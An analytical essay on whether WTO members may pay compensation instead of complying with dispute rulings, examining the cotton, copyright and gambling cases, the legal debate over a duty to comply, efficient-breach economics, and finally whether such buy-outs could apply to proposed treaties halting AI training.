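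These five disputes amount to about 2 per cent of the 205 original panel reports that Vidigal counts to the end of 2019. Buy-outs are more common among disputes in which the winner tries to retaliate. Four of the five reached arbitration over retaliation, though two of those settled before the arbitrators decided. Vidigal counts only 14 disputes that went to such arbitration, and he may not include the unfinished ones.

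The true number of buy-outs is probably higher than five. Mercurio wrote in 2009 that states had used trade compensation only once, in the liquor case, but he did not explain how he searched. A government can also include compensation in a wider trade deal, where it is hard to recognize.

States that fail to comply often pay nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *WTO Dispute Settlement* (2011) counted 11 cases in which the United States had not carried out a ruling or had acted without fully resolving the dispute. By then the United States had paid cash in the cotton and copyright cases. Mercurio argues that winners seldom favour trade compensation because more efficient exporters from other countries may take most of the benefit, and because the loser can end the compensation when it likes. The beef quota illustrates the first problem, since the United States waited ten years for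 a reserved share.

Cash avoids the first problem, but only the United States paid any in these five disputes. Both times it based regular payments on a figure that arbitrators had already set, and sent the money to an industry fund. Using such a figure makes a cash deal easier to negotiate, but it also ties the payment to the winner's loss, which can be far less than the measure is worth to the loser.

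All five arrangements began before 2020. Since then, a losing state has often been able to block the ruling instead of paying, by appealing to the vacant Appellate Body. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case over tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Older authorizations to retaliate are still useful, as the United States showed in 2019 when it used one from 1999 to bargain over beef.

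### Who gets paid, and does reform follow?

The winning countries that obtained something had large markets or a credible way to hurt the losing country's exporters. The United States and Canada were already retaliating over beef, and Brazil was days from retaliating over cotton. The EU obtained only a small sum over copyright, but its proven loss was also small. Indonesia had a retaliation request pending and received mostly conditional promises. Antigua was authorized to retaliate but was afraid to, and it received nothing, even though the United States compensated several larger WTO members for withdrawing its gambling commitment.

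Full reform followed payment at most once, in Japan. The cotton programmes changed in part, and the other three measures stayed in place. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate of compliance, since one more success would double it. They also do not show that payment causes delay, because governments pay when reform is politically difficult, and they would be slow to comply then anyway.

The legislative timetable seems to matter more than the form of payment. Japan had passed a law that set dates for the change. The expiry of the American farm bill gave Congress an occasion to change the cotton programmes. Section 110(5) has no expiry date, so Congress did not have to act when the three years covered by the payment ended in 2004, and it has left the exemption in place since.

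## Does WTO law give the loser a right to pay instead of comply?

On the better reading of the treaty, WTO law does not give the loser this right. A state that loses a WTO case must change its measure, and paying does not end that duty. The winner can agree to take money and drop its claims, as Brazil did over cotton, but the loser cannot force the winner to accept. The treaty's wording leaves some room for argument, and two American trade lawyers began that argument soon after the WTO opened.

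### Three choices or one duty?

Judith Bello (1996), in *The WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding*, tried to reassure Americans who feared that the new organization would override their laws. She argued that WTO rules are "not 'binding' in the traditional sense", because the WTO has no police, cannot issue injunctions and does not award damages. She wrote that a losing state could comply, keep its measure and compensate the winner, or keep it and accept retaliation. The only firm duty, in her account, was to preserve the overall balance of concessions that members had negotiated.

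Bello drew on how GATT members had always treated tariffs. Article XXVIII of the GATT lets a government raise a tariff above the level it promised if it compensates by cutting other tariffs. She thought dispute settlement offered the same flexibility for other promises. For example, the United States could block imports for environmental reasons, but it might have to offer compensation.

John Jackson (1997), in *The WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding—Misunderstandings on the Nature of Legal Obligation*, replied that an adopted ruling creates a duty under international law to bring the measure into line with WTO rules. Compensation and retaliation are fallbacks for when a state fails in that duty. The WTO's lack of a police force is weak evidence against such a duty, because international law in general has no police.

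Jackson also explained why it matters whether a ruling is legally binding, even though no police force can enforce it. American courts consider the country's international obligations when they interpret its statutes. A state in open breach also finds it harder to complain about others. In the 1970s the United States refused to follow a GATT ruling against its tax breaks for exporters. When it then objected to other countries' subsidies, they asked why they should take the complaint seriously.

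Bello later changed her mind about the legal point. In a 2001 book review, quoted in Jackson's *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports* (2004), she accepted that a state that pays or suffers retaliation "is not satisfying its legal obligation". She still thought it realistic of the WTO not to try to force compliance. By then two law professors, Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes, had taken up the argument for an option to pay, and Jackson wrote his second article largely to answer them.

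### What the text supports

In 1997 Jackson admitted that the DSU does not "nail down" whether the loser must comply, although some of the diplomats who helped negotiate it told him they thought they had settled the matter. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, each member undertakes to comply with the International Court of Justice's decision in any case to which it is a party. The DSU has no such sentence, so both sides have to argue from other clauses.

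The best evidence for a duty to comply is that, under Article 22.8, the DSB continues to supervise a loser that has paid compensation but has not complied. If payment ended the duty, the DSB would have nothing left to supervise. Article 26 is nearly as strong evidence. Under it, a state whose measure has harmed another member without breaking any rule has "no obligation to withdraw the measure". The drafters would hardly have needed that exemption if states that broke the rules could also keep their measures. Article 3.7 also supports a duty to comply, since it allows compensation only until the state withdraws the measure.

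Article 22.1 is more ambiguous, stating that neither compensation nor retaliation "is preferred to full implementation". According to *Efficient Breach, Reliance and Contract Remedies at the WTO* (Collins, 2009), Schwartz and Sykes relied on this wording because a country that chooses a less preferred option has not necessarily broken a rule. But the same article calls both alternatives temporary, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent right to pay. This objection is weakened because no clause limits how long "temporary" can last, and the EU's interim arrangement on beef is already 17 years old.

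Jackson also relied on GATT practice. He argued that for at least the second half of the GATT's 47 years, governments treated adopted reports as binding, and losing governments blocked adoption because they did not want to be bound. That is plausible, but a government might also block a report to avoid embarrassment or retaliation.

Article XVI:4 of the agreement establishing the WTO says every member "shall ensure the conformity of its laws" with its obligations. In 1997 he thought the clause was circular, since it depends on what the obligations are, but in 2004 he called it an important basis for the duty to comply. The clause is more useful than his first reaction suggests. The United States had promised not to subsidize exports long before a panel ruled on GSM-102, and that promise was still in force, so the ruling did not need to create a new duty.

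The main argument for a right to pay instead of comply is that retaliation is limited to the amount of the harm, and the limit does not rise even if the loser refuses to comply for years. On this view, governments that wanted to compel compliance would have agreed on harsher penalties, and a charge equal to the harm looks more like a price. Jackson called this conjecture, and thought governments more likely wanted to stop an international body from punishing them too severely.

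General international law provides a better answer. It also requires an injured state's response to be proportionate to its injury, yet the state that broke the obligation must still perform it. If limits on retaliation made compliance optional, almost every treaty obligation would be optional.

Supporters of a right to pay can also point to the history of the GATT. Jackson conceded that early drafts may have mixed the article on disputes with the escape clause, which lets a government suspend a concession. The drafters eventually separated the two. Jackson also noted that senior American trade officials gave testimony to Congress in 1994 that might imply an option to pay instead of comply. He gave little weight to such statements because officials make them to win votes.

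The rules on renegotiating tariffs also count against Bello's conclusion. A government that follows Article XXVIII to renegotiate a tariff commits no breach. Zimmermann (2011), in *Toleration of Temporary Non-Compliance*, distinguishes this kind of flexibility, which the agreements provide, from breaking a promise. Where WTO members wanted to let one another out of a promise in exchange for compensation, they wrote a procedure for it, and they wrote none for a state that has lost a case.

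One part of Article 22.8 favours the loser, because it also lets retaliation end while the measure stays in place. In his list of arguments, Jackson quotes only the requirement to remove the measure. The omission makes his case look more clear-cut than it is, but the result is the same, because ending the retaliation does not end the duty to comply.

Zimmermann overstates the agreement with Jackson's reading of the law by saying that only Schwartz and Sykes dispute it. Collins counts Andrew Green and Michael Trebilcock among their supporters, and himself considers it "at least arguable" that the DSU contemplates remedies other than strict compliance. He relies partly on the reference to the optimal use of resources in the WTO agreement's preamble, though he concedes in a footnote that the phrase specifically concerns sustainable development and the environment.

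### What the duty is worth without enforcement

Zimmermann accepts that the duty to comply persists but describes the WTO as a system of "breach and pay" in practice, at least for a time. He considers this a useful safety valve for the rare cases when a government finds it politically impossible to comply by the deadline. Trachtman (2005) goes further in a draft paper, *Ubi Remedium, Ibi Ius at the WTO*. He agrees that the formal duty seems to be simply to comply, but argues that a weak remedy leaves the winner with a weaker right than the text suggests.

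That is true of Antigua, whose right has brought it nothing. But most losing states do comply or settle, and the threat of retaliation alone does not obviously explain why. Trachtman suggests that reputation is part of the reason, since a government that breaks its promises will find it harder to get new ones from others. He expects the effect to be weaker when both sides had respectable legal arguments, as in the beef hormone dispute. He also cites the economist Chad Bown, who found only limited evidence that harm to reputation is large enough to affect behaviour.

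Zimmermann reports the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc's explanation of why governments might tolerate paying in practice but not write a right to pay into the treaty. Pelc argues that governments join trade agreements partly to resist domestic industries that want protection, and that an explicit right to buy out would encourage those industries to ask for it. Zimmermann finds this convincing as an account of the drafting, but he points out that anyone who reads the DSU can already see that temporary breach is possible, so the missing clause cannot be what keeps long-term breaches rare.

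### Why the winner's consent matters

Pauwelyn (2006), in *How Strongly Should We Protect and Enforce International Law?*, separates the question whether a rule is binding from the question how strongly the law protects the person who benefits from it. He borrows his categories from a 1972 article on domestic law by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed:

- Under a rule of inalienability, the holder cannot give up the right even willingly. People may not sell their kidneys, for example.
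- Under a property rule, someone else can acquire the right only with the holder's consent. A buyer cannot take a house by leaving its market value on the doorstep.
- Under a liability rule, someone else can take the right without consent by paying compensation. A government that needs land for a road can expropriate it on these terms.

All three rules are binding law. A factory that refuses to pay a pollution tax breaks the law, even though it could have polluted lawfully by paying. So Jackson could be right that WTO rulings are binding, and the loser could still have a right to pay instead of complying, because a treaty could bind states to a choice between the two.

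Pauwelyn argues that international law protects obligations with a property rule unless a treaty provides otherwise. States can amend their treaties, consent to a breach or waive their claims, but a state cannot decide on its own to pay compensation instead of meeting its obligation to another. A few basic prohibitions, such as those on genocide and slavery, are inalienable.

He finds it odd that a legal system with such weak enforcement should protect rights so strongly. He suggests that international law may require full performance as a way of getting states to at least pay, just as an unenforced speed limit of 40 miles an hour might bring drivers down to 60. He does not think this fully explains it, because most states perform most of their obligations instead of paying.

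The cotton case fits the property rule well, because Brazil gave up its retaliation only on terms it had accepted. But Brazil sold something narrower than permission to subsidize. In general international law, an injured state can consent to a continuing breach, which makes the conduct lawful toward that state. It can also waive its claim, after which it can no longer hold the other state responsible, though the conduct may still be unlawful.

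The 2014 settlement looks more like a waiver. The letter to the DSB that USTR published with the settlement left the two governments' other rights and obligations under the WTO agreement unchanged. The United States paid for protection from Brazil's claims, but Brazil did not declare the subsidies legal.

Antigua has never agreed to anything similar. Suppose the United States had paid it the arbitrators' figure of $21 million every year since the 2006 deadline. Under a liability rule, those payments would have entitled the United States to keep its gambling laws unchanged, whereas under a property rule Antigua could still insist that they change. Under WTO law, paying that amount would not give the United States the right to keep the laws.

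Under the property rule, Antigua and Brazil were equally free to refuse a deal, but the rule gave neither a way to get one.

The United States' attempt to withdraw its gambling commitment came closer to a liability rule, because arbitrators, not Antigua, would have made the final decision on whether the compensation was adequate. But a withdrawal applies to future obligations and does not make an earlier breach lawful.

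### What general international law adds

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted a set of articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but lawyers largely accept their main provisions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Four of them bear directly on buy-outs:

- Article 29: a state that breaks an obligation still has to perform it.
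- Article 30: the state must stop a continuing breach and, if circumstances require, give assurances that it will not repeat it.
- Article 35: the state must restore the situation that existed before the breach. It is excused if this is impossible, or if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation.
- Article 36: the state must pay for any damage that restitution does not repair.

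Pauwelyn gives the example of a government that illegally confiscates another country's embassy. It has to return the building rather than keep it and pay its market value, unless one of the exceptions in Article 35 applies. Those exceptions concern only the repair of past harm. Under Articles 29 and 30, a state has to stop the breach even if compliance would be extremely expensive, unless the injured state agrees otherwise or some separate excuse applies.

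International courts have been more cautious about ordering states to perform their obligations than the articles suggest. Pauwelyn and Trachtman cite Christine Gray's finding that the International Court of Justice has generally not ordered restitution or performance unless the states had agreed to that remedy. In an oil dispute with Libya, one arbitrator thought forcing a state to make restitution would be an "intolerable interference" with its sovereignty. But a state is still bound by its obligation even if a court is reluctant to order performance.

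Under Article 55 of the Commission's articles, special rules in a treaty replace the general ones, but only to the extent that they cover the same point. The Commission's commentary treats some WTO remedies as special rules of this kind. The two sets of rules compare as follows:

| Question | General international law | WTO law |
|---|---|---|
| Does the duty to perform continue after a breach? | Yes (Article 29) | Yes, on the better reading |
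| When must the state stop the breach? | At once (Article 30) | By the end of a reasonable period, if it cannot comply immediately |
| Must it repair past harm? | Yes (Articles 35 and 36) | Almost never |
| Is compensation compulsory? | Yes, for harm that restitution leaves unrepaired (Article 36) | No, both sides must agree |
| May the injured state retaliate without permission? | Yes, in proportion to its injury | No |

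WTO members have therefore replaced the general rules on past harm and retaliation and given the loser extra time. They have not replaced the rule that a party that breaches an obligation must still perform it. That rule largely fills the gap Jackson found in the DSU. Because performance is already the general rule, anyone who claims a right to pay instead has to find a clause that grants it. The DSU's lack of a sentence like Article 94 of the UN Charter is not enough to establish that right.

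The rules on actionable subsidies come closest to giving the loser such a right. Trachtman observes that a state with a duty either to avoid pollution or to clean it up has no strict duty to avoid it. Similarly, the United States could have kept its marketing loans if it had removed the harm they caused. But funding a Brazilian institute did not remove that harm, because it did not raise the world price of cotton. The subsidy agreement's compensation provision does not create a right to pay either, because it requires the winner's consent.

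### A power to settle

WTO law does not give the loser a right to pay instead of complying. Under such a right, the loser could act without the winner's consent, arbitrators would set the amount, and payment would end the duty to comply. The DSU instead lets the two sides settle by agreement. The winner can refuse, or ask for more than it has lost, and the terms they negotiate determine which of its claims end.

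Under Article 3.7, a solution that both sides accept is "clearly" preferred, and withdrawal of the measure becomes the first objective only if they cannot find one. But Article 3.5 requires the solution to be consistent with the WTO agreements. This is stricter than general international law, under which, Pauwelyn notes, a settlement need not fully comply with the treaty in dispute. Jackson sees "a certain element of opting out" in settlements, but only within the limit set by Article 3.5.

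The cotton settlement may not have met the condition. Article 3.5 applies to "all solutions to matters formally raised", and the matter Brazil had raised was the subsidies. A deal that leaves an unlawful subsidy in place is hard to describe as a consistent solution. One could argue, however, that only the terms of a deal have to be lawful, and that a government breaks no WTO rule by paying another or by promising not to sue. Neither government had any reason to object, so an objection would have had to come from another member.

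Other members were free to object, because the settlement did not bind them. The promise not to bring new cases was Brazil's alone. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two parties to a multilateral treaty can change it between themselves only if the treaty does not prohibit this, the other parties keep their rights and the change is compatible with the treaty's purpose. (They can also do so if the treaty expressly allows it.)

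How much two states can settle between themselves depends on the kind of obligation. Pauwelyn argues that states owe most duties under human rights and environmental treaties to all the other parties collectively, so two of them cannot set such a duty aside by agreement. But he regards most trade obligations as bundles of two-way promises. One country can give up its right to a low tariff without affecting the other countries' rights.

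That description fits a tariff better than the cotton subsidies, which lowered the price for growers everywhere. Benin and Mali kept their own legal claims when Brazil settled, but they could not rely on Brazil's victory alone. In the Japanese liquor case, the Appellate Body said that adopted panel reports bind only the parties to the dispute. Another cotton-producing country would have had to bring its own case and prove its own losses.

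Jackson's strongest policy argument against a right to pay is that it would favour rich countries, because poor ones could not afford to use it, and would make the rules less reliable for traders and for governments that had no part in the deal. The cotton settlement shows that a power to settle can have some of the same effects, since the United States paid Brazil and left the West African governments with only their unused claims.

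## When is paying better than complying, and for whom?

Even if WTO law does not let a state pay instead of complying, states might be better off if it did. Under a test that economists take from contract law, paying is better when the state that breaks the rule gains more than everyone else loses, because it could then compensate them all and still gain. The cotton payments could not show whether the subsidies passed this test, because the payments were based on only about 5 per cent of the harm the arbitrators had estimated.

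### Efficient breach

Suppose that breaking a promise gains one state 80 and costs its trading partner 60. If the first state pays the second 60, the second is as well off as if the first had kept its promise, and the first still gains 20. Economists call this an efficient breach, and contract lawyers call a payment that fully compensates the victim in this way expectation damages. Requiring this payment also deters wasteful breaches, because a state that would gain only 50 will not pay 60.

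A strict duty to perform can produce the same result if the two states can bargain. The first would offer up to 80 for permission to break its promise, and the second would accept anything above 60. But they share the surplus under the strict duty (a property rule), while under the damages rule (a liability rule) the state that breaks its promise keeps all of it.

Either rule can fail. If a court sets damages at 90 by mistake, it prevents the efficient breach. If it sets them at 30, a state will go ahead with a breach that gains it 40 but loses its partner 60. Under the strict duty to comply, bargaining may break down, especially when many states must agree. Suppose six countries each lose 10 from the breach. If each demands 14 for its consent, the total is 84, which is more than the breach is worth, so there is no deal and nobody gains.

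Schwartz and Sykes (2002) argue in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System* that governments designed WTO remedies to permit efficient breach. They treat trade agreements as contracts between politicians, who count their gains in votes and campaign contributions. Because no government can foresee every change in its domestic politics, all of them benefit from a rule that lets a government break a promise when keeping it would lose that government more political support than the others would gain.

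They think governments chose a liability rule because of the danger of deadlock. A tariff promise benefits every WTO member (144 when they wrote), so a state that needed consent to withdraw one might have to satisfy dozens of governments. Article XXVIII of the GATT avoids this by letting the state go ahead without agreement, after which the others may withdraw concessions of equal value. In their view, the limit on retaliation has the same effect after a ruling, because it lets the loser "buy out" of its violation by accepting retaliation up to a level set by an arbitrator.

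Under the GATT, a losing state could veto retaliation, so injured states increasingly acted on their own. Section 301, an American law, let the US government decide how much to retaliate. Schwartz and Sykes argue that the WTO introduced formal sanctions mainly to limit such retaliation. They don't think compliance had needed formal sanctions. Under the GATT, governments already had to worry about their reputations and about unilateral retaliation, and developed countries' average tariffs fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1947 to about 5 per cent.

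Their theory explains well why WTO arbitrators count only the winning state's loss from a breach (60) and not the losing state's gain (80). The argument about deadlock is weaker for disputes than for tariff negotiations, because a losing state has to settle only with the governments that sued. In the cotton case, the United States had to satisfy only Brazil. The historical claim is also hard to check, since they argue that outsiders could not tell when unilateral retaliation was excessive.

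### Why retaliation is a poor substitute for cash

Retaliation can prevent an efficient breach even when arbitrators measure the harm correctly. Suppose a breach is worth 80 to one state and costs another 60. If the victim recovers its 60 through tariffs that cost the breaching state 90, that state will comply, and the surplus of 20 is lost. The economist Mostafa Beshkar used this point to argue against treating retaliation like contract damages. A cash payment costs the payer about what the recipient gains, but a tariff also destroys some trade that both sides valued.

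A tariff benefits the country imposing it only if foreign sellers lower their prices. Suppose Brazil imports 1,000 American cars at $20,000 each and imposes a tariff of $2,000 per car. The exporters cut their price to $19,000, Brazilian buyers pay $21,000, and sales fall to 900. Brazil gains $1,000 from the exporters on each car still sold, or $900,000, but the buyers who give up the other 100 cars lose about $50,000, so Brazil is about $850,000 better off. The exporters lose the $900,000 plus about $50,000 of profit on the lost sales, or about $950,000 in total.

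If Brazil set the tariff so high that no cars arrived, it would collect no revenue and its buyers would lose the benefit of the imports. Winning states have still often chosen such tariffs because they are easy to apply. Arbitrators specify a value of trade, and the winner blocks imports worth that much.

Equal amounts of lost trade do not mean equal losses. Suppose a lower cotton price costs Brazil $60 million, and its cotton exports fall by half a per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price. Its lost exports, valued at the old price, are then $30 million. Brazil responds by cutting car imports by $30 million. If American car exports fall by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price, a small price cut accounts for the whole reduction, and Brazil gains only about $10 million from cheaper cars. The two amounts would match only if American car exporters and Brazilian cotton exporters responded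 equally to prices. (This calculation is for small changes and ignores domestic politics.)

*Remedies in the WTO* (Bagwell 2007) gives another reason why equivalent retaliation may undercompensate the winner. In its simple model with two countries and two goods, equivalent retaliation restores the prices at which the countries trade, but both trade less than before. If the winner wanted the lost trade, it is still worse off. Full compensation would require more than equivalent retaliation, and the excess would have to grow with the size of the breach. Bagwell doubts that arbitrators could calculate it, because they would need to know how much the government values each industry and its consumers.

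Retaliation can cost the loser more than it gained from the breach and still not fully compensate the winner. Suspending intellectual property rights may be closer to a cash payment, because it transfers profit from foreign owners to local firms or consumers. But it could discourage research, and it works only if the winner can use the rights.

Wasteful retaliation can still be useful as a threat. If the losing state expects retaliation to cost it 90, it will prefer to pay the winner between 60 and 80 in cash. The cotton deal followed this pattern, with cash replacing the threatened tariffs.

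### Would cash damages work better?

Bagwell sees two advantages in cash. It can transfer wealth without changing prices or reducing trade, and, unlike most tariff cuts, it can go to the winner alone. But governments have to raise the money, and taxes discourage some work and investment. If each dollar of tax revenue costs the economy $1.25, a payment of 60 costs the payer 75, which leaves 5 of the original surplus. If each dollar of revenue costs $1.34 or more, nothing is left.

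Sykes doubts that paying cash damages to the exporters injured by a breach would improve the WTO system. Under current rules, those exporters usually gain nothing from retaliation, so he calls the system "decoupled". In *Optimal Sanctions in the WTO*, whose abstract and conclusion appear in the blog post *Alan Sykes on Enforcing WTO Obligations*, he argues that this may well be the better arrangement and that the case for paying exporters directly is weak.

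Decoupling may give injured firms a reason to limit their losses. A cotton farmer who expects full compensation for every unprofitable bale has little reason to switch to soybeans. The Brazilian Cotton Institute largely avoided this problem by financing industry projects rather than paying farmers for their individual losses.

Mercurio accepts many criticisms of retaliation. When the United States retaliated over European banana rules, for example, its tariffs protected American makers of biscuits and cheese but did nothing for the companies that sold bananas. But he concludes that neither tariff cuts nor cash would fix retaliation's main faults, and that relying on compensation could lead more states to disobey rulings.

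The cotton case shows how payment might weaken the pressure to comply. Once cash from a government fund had replaced the threatened tariffs, American makers of cars and medicines had less reason to care what Congress did about cotton. But Congress had already kept the main cotton programmes for more than four years after the deadline, while the United States was paying nothing, so the payments alone do not explain the delay.

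More disobedience can also leave both states better off economically. If a breach gains one state 80 and harms the other by 60, any payment between 60 and 80 benefits both. Mercurio observes that the DSU does not specify whether retaliation is meant to restore a balance, force compliance or punish. His objection is strongest if the aim is compliance, but it also has force if states pay too little for disobeying.

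Bagwell would keep cash compensation voluntary and retain retaliation as a backup, because a government that refuses to obey a ruling may also refuse to pay. Large states would then benefit most, since their threats to retaliate are more credible.

### When a strict duty serves states better

Paying damages works better for some promises than for others. Maggi and Staiger (2009), in *Breach, Remedies and Dispute Settlement in Trade Agreements*, model two governments that sign an agreement, including the damages for breaking it, before they know how much one of them will gain from a breach. Zero damages leave that government free to break its promise, while prohibitively high damages give it a strict duty to perform. Both extremes are property rules, because each gives one government a right that it can sell to the other. Damages set anywhere in between are a liability rule.

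The governments can bargain before and after a ruling, but any transfer between them wastes some value, as retaliation does. If a quarter of the amount transferred is wasted and the victim loses 60 from a breach, the best rule depends on how uncertain the breaching government's gain is.

If the gain will be either 55 or 65, a strict duty works well because the governments miss a surplus of at most 5. Compensating the victim in full to capture that surplus would waste 15.

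If the gain from breaching will be either 24 or 200, moderate damages work better. With damages of 20, a breach costs 25 including the waste, so a government that would gain 24 keeps its promise. One that would gain 200 pays the 20, and only 5 is wasted. Under a strict duty, it would have to pay the victim at least 60 for permission, wasting 15. A free right to breach would do slightly worse than moderate damages, because when the gain was 24, the victim would have to pay the government 24 to comply, wasting 6.

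The victim in this example recovers only 20 of its 60. Maggi and Staiger show that when a liability rule is best, damages should fall short of the victim's full loss, because transfers are wasteful. Governments could accept this when they sign if they think they are equally likely to be on either side of a future dispute. In a version of the model where the tribunal can partly estimate how much the breach is worth, damages should also fall as that estimate rises, whereas ordinary contract damages depend only on the victim's loss.

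Their main results are as follows:

- **A property rule** is better when states are fairly certain how much a breach will be worth, when transfers are very wasteful, or when a tribunal can estimate the gain accurately. An accurate tribunal can give the right to whichever side values it more.
- **A liability rule** is better when transfers waste little, and tends to be better when the value of a breach is very uncertain.

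Economists who study domestic law usually favour damages when bargaining is difficult, because damages make agreement unnecessary. In trade disputes, however, damages often take the form of retaliation, which is wasteful, so the more often a rule leads to damages, the more waste it is likely to cause.

The model describes a single industry in two countries, so we can learn little from it about cotton growers in countries that were not parties to the case. It also assumes that states will respect whatever they agree. When the two economists wrote in 2009, they knew of only one WTO dispute settled with cash, the copyright case. The cotton payments began the following year and reduced the waste that makes damages unattractive in their model.

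### The theory and the cotton figures

A price prevents wasteful breaches only if it reflects the harm to everyone. The $147.3 million a year that the United States paid reflected only Brazil's 5.1 per cent share of the estimated $2.905 billion in harm to foreign growers. In the example where a breach harms others by 60, the equivalent price would be about 3. A state that gained only 10 would pay it and breach, leaving the world 50 worse off.

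| Annual gain to the United States from keeping the programmes | What a price of $147.3 million leads it to do | Is the breach efficient on the arbitrators' figure for harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Below $147.3 million | Comply | No |
| Between $147.3 million and $2.905 billion | Pay and continue | No |
| Above $2.905 billion | Pay and continue | Yes |

The payments are therefore evidence only that the American government valued keeping the programmes at more than $147.3 million a year. At that price, it would have made the same decision whether the gain was $200 million or $4 billion. American support for cotton averaged about $3.55 billion a year after 2000 (or $3.4 billion from 2000 to 2010, by the Congressional Research Service's count), so the payment added about 4 per cent to the cost. Paying for the whole estimated harm would have added more than 80 per cent.

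The $3.55 billion is what taxpayers spent on all cotton support, including programmes that Brazil did not successfully challenge, so it does not measure what the United States gained. Congress presumably thought the support was worth the expense, but nobody measured how much it would have lost politically by ending the condemned programmes.

Maggi and Staiger recommend damages below the victim's full loss, but their argument does not justify the low price in the cotton case. Their discount depends on how wasteful transfers are and how uncertain the gain is, while the cotton discount came from Brazil's share of production. If a country with 20 per cent of foreign production had sued instead, the same method would have produced a price nearly four times as high for the same subsidies.

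The method would work if every injured country sued, because their shares would add up to the whole harm, but most cotton-growing countries did not sue. Letting one complainant retaliate for the whole subsidy, as in the dispute over American tax breaks for exporters, would bring the penalty closer to the total harm, but the penalty would be too large if other countries also sued.

Even the $2.905 billion is an uncertain estimate of the total harm. It counts growers' lost sales instead of their lost profit, and it leaves out the benefit of cheaper cotton to foreign textile mills. The United States exported most of its cotton, so these mills gained from the lower price, possibly by more than the growers lost in profit. The subsidies would still be inefficient if every dollar counts equally, because in a competitive market such a subsidy costs taxpayers more than growers and buyers gain from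 it.

### Producers, consumers and political gain

Governments give some groups' gains and losses more weight than others'. Suppose Brazil grows 100 bales of cotton and its mills buy 60 of them. If the price falls by $1 a bale, growers lose $100 and mills save $60, so the country loses $40. A government that gives growers twice the weight of mills would put its loss at $140 (2 × $100 − $60). Arbitrators cannot observe these weights, so they cannot know what payment would satisfy the government.

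Schwartz and Sykes measure both the gain from a breach and its cost to other governments in political terms. They would therefore call a breach efficient if it gained the government 80 in support from a well-organized industry and cost other governments 60, even if consumers and taxpayers lost more than the industry gained. They answer this objection by saying that politicians write trade agreements for their own purposes, so political support is the right measure for explaining what the agreements contain. That is reasonable as an explanation, but it does not show that the result is good for the public.

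The pressure to comply also depends on who pays. A company that breaks a contract pays the damages out of its own profits, but in the cotton case taxpayers paid, so the members of Congress who defended the subsidies did not have to ask the growers for the money. That weakened any pressure the payments might have put on Congress to comply.

### Unpaid past harm

WTO remedies cover only the period after the compliance deadline, so even a perfectly calculated charge comes too late to deter some breaches. Suppose a measure earns one state 40 a year and costs others 60. A charge of 60 a year from the start would prevent this wasteful measure. If the charge begins only after four years, the state can gain 160, impose losses of 240 and then comply without paying. Trade lawyers sometimes call this the "three-year free pass".

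Schwartz and Sykes answer that flagrant cheating is rare and that many disputes concern rules whose meaning is unclear. Litigating such a dispute helps every member by clarifying the rule, and penalties for past conduct might discourage states from litigating. Schwartz and Sykes rely on reputation and domestic politics to deter clearer violations.

That reply works less well for cotton, because the Step 2 payments plainly broke the subsidy agreement and the United States kept them for thirteen months after the deadline. A rule could require states to pay for past harm only when the violation was clear, but states would then litigate over what counted as clear.

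### States that cannot retaliate

A liability rule protects a state only if it can collect. Bagwell cites a study he wrote with Petros Mavroidis and Robert Staiger, which found no dispute up to June 2003 in which a developing country had retaliated to induce compliance, even when the losing state had failed to comply. Some economists are unsympathetic. They argue that a country too small to hurt others by raising its tariffs gave them little by lowering them. That argument is hard to accept for Antigua, which lost a large export industry.

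In 2002 Mexico proposed letting states sell their right to retaliate. A small country could auction the right to a larger one that would benefit from raising tariffs. The state that lost the case might also be allowed to bid, to buy the right and cancel it. The small country would receive cash either way, and the state that lost would face a more credible threat of retaliation. Bagwell thinks the idea deserves study but advises against adopting it yet, because its other effects are poorly understood.

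An auction might have helped Antigua, which could have sold its right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year to a country with less to fear from the United States. Washington could still have threatened Antigua over the sale. Mercurio points out that many poor countries depend on aid and trade preferences from the governments they would have to sue, and he doubts that any change to the DSU can remove their fear of reprisal.

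### The value of a safety valve

Bagwell argues that governments may cut tariffs further if they know they can adjust the bargain when circumstances change. A state that expected to be bound whatever happened might offer smaller cuts or refuse to sign. On this view, the agreement still leaves its members better off, even though its flexibility allows some later breaches.

The WTO agreements already give governments some legal ways out of their commitments, including temporary protection for struggling industries and renegotiation of tariffs. Schwartz and Sykes argue that these do not cover every problem. If European governments could not politically accept hormone-treated beef, for example, a higher tariff on all beef would not have helped, because they needed to keep a ban that the rules did not allow.

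But each government also signs to obtain promises from others, and if it can break its promises cheaply, so can they. If a breach causes other states a loss of 60 and the compensation is 60, each government can expect its partners to keep their promises unless they have a strong reason not to. If the compensation is only 3, it must expect them to break their promises for very small gains, and it has less reason to offer anything in return.

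## Could a state pay its way out of a duty to halt AI training?

As of late November 2026, no treaty in force requires any government to halt AI training, the computing process that gives a model its abilities. Two published draft treaties would create that duty, and neither lets a violator pay instead of stopping. A payment option would work worse than it did for cotton, because the harm from a dangerous training run is hard to price and could be permanent, and most of the people at risk would receive nothing. The violator could also gain far more by continuing to train than any state has paid in a trade dispute.

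### What exists in late 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to talk about AI. In September their presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI emergencies (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

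None of these commitments limits training. In Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. President Xi asked for coordination on safety. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

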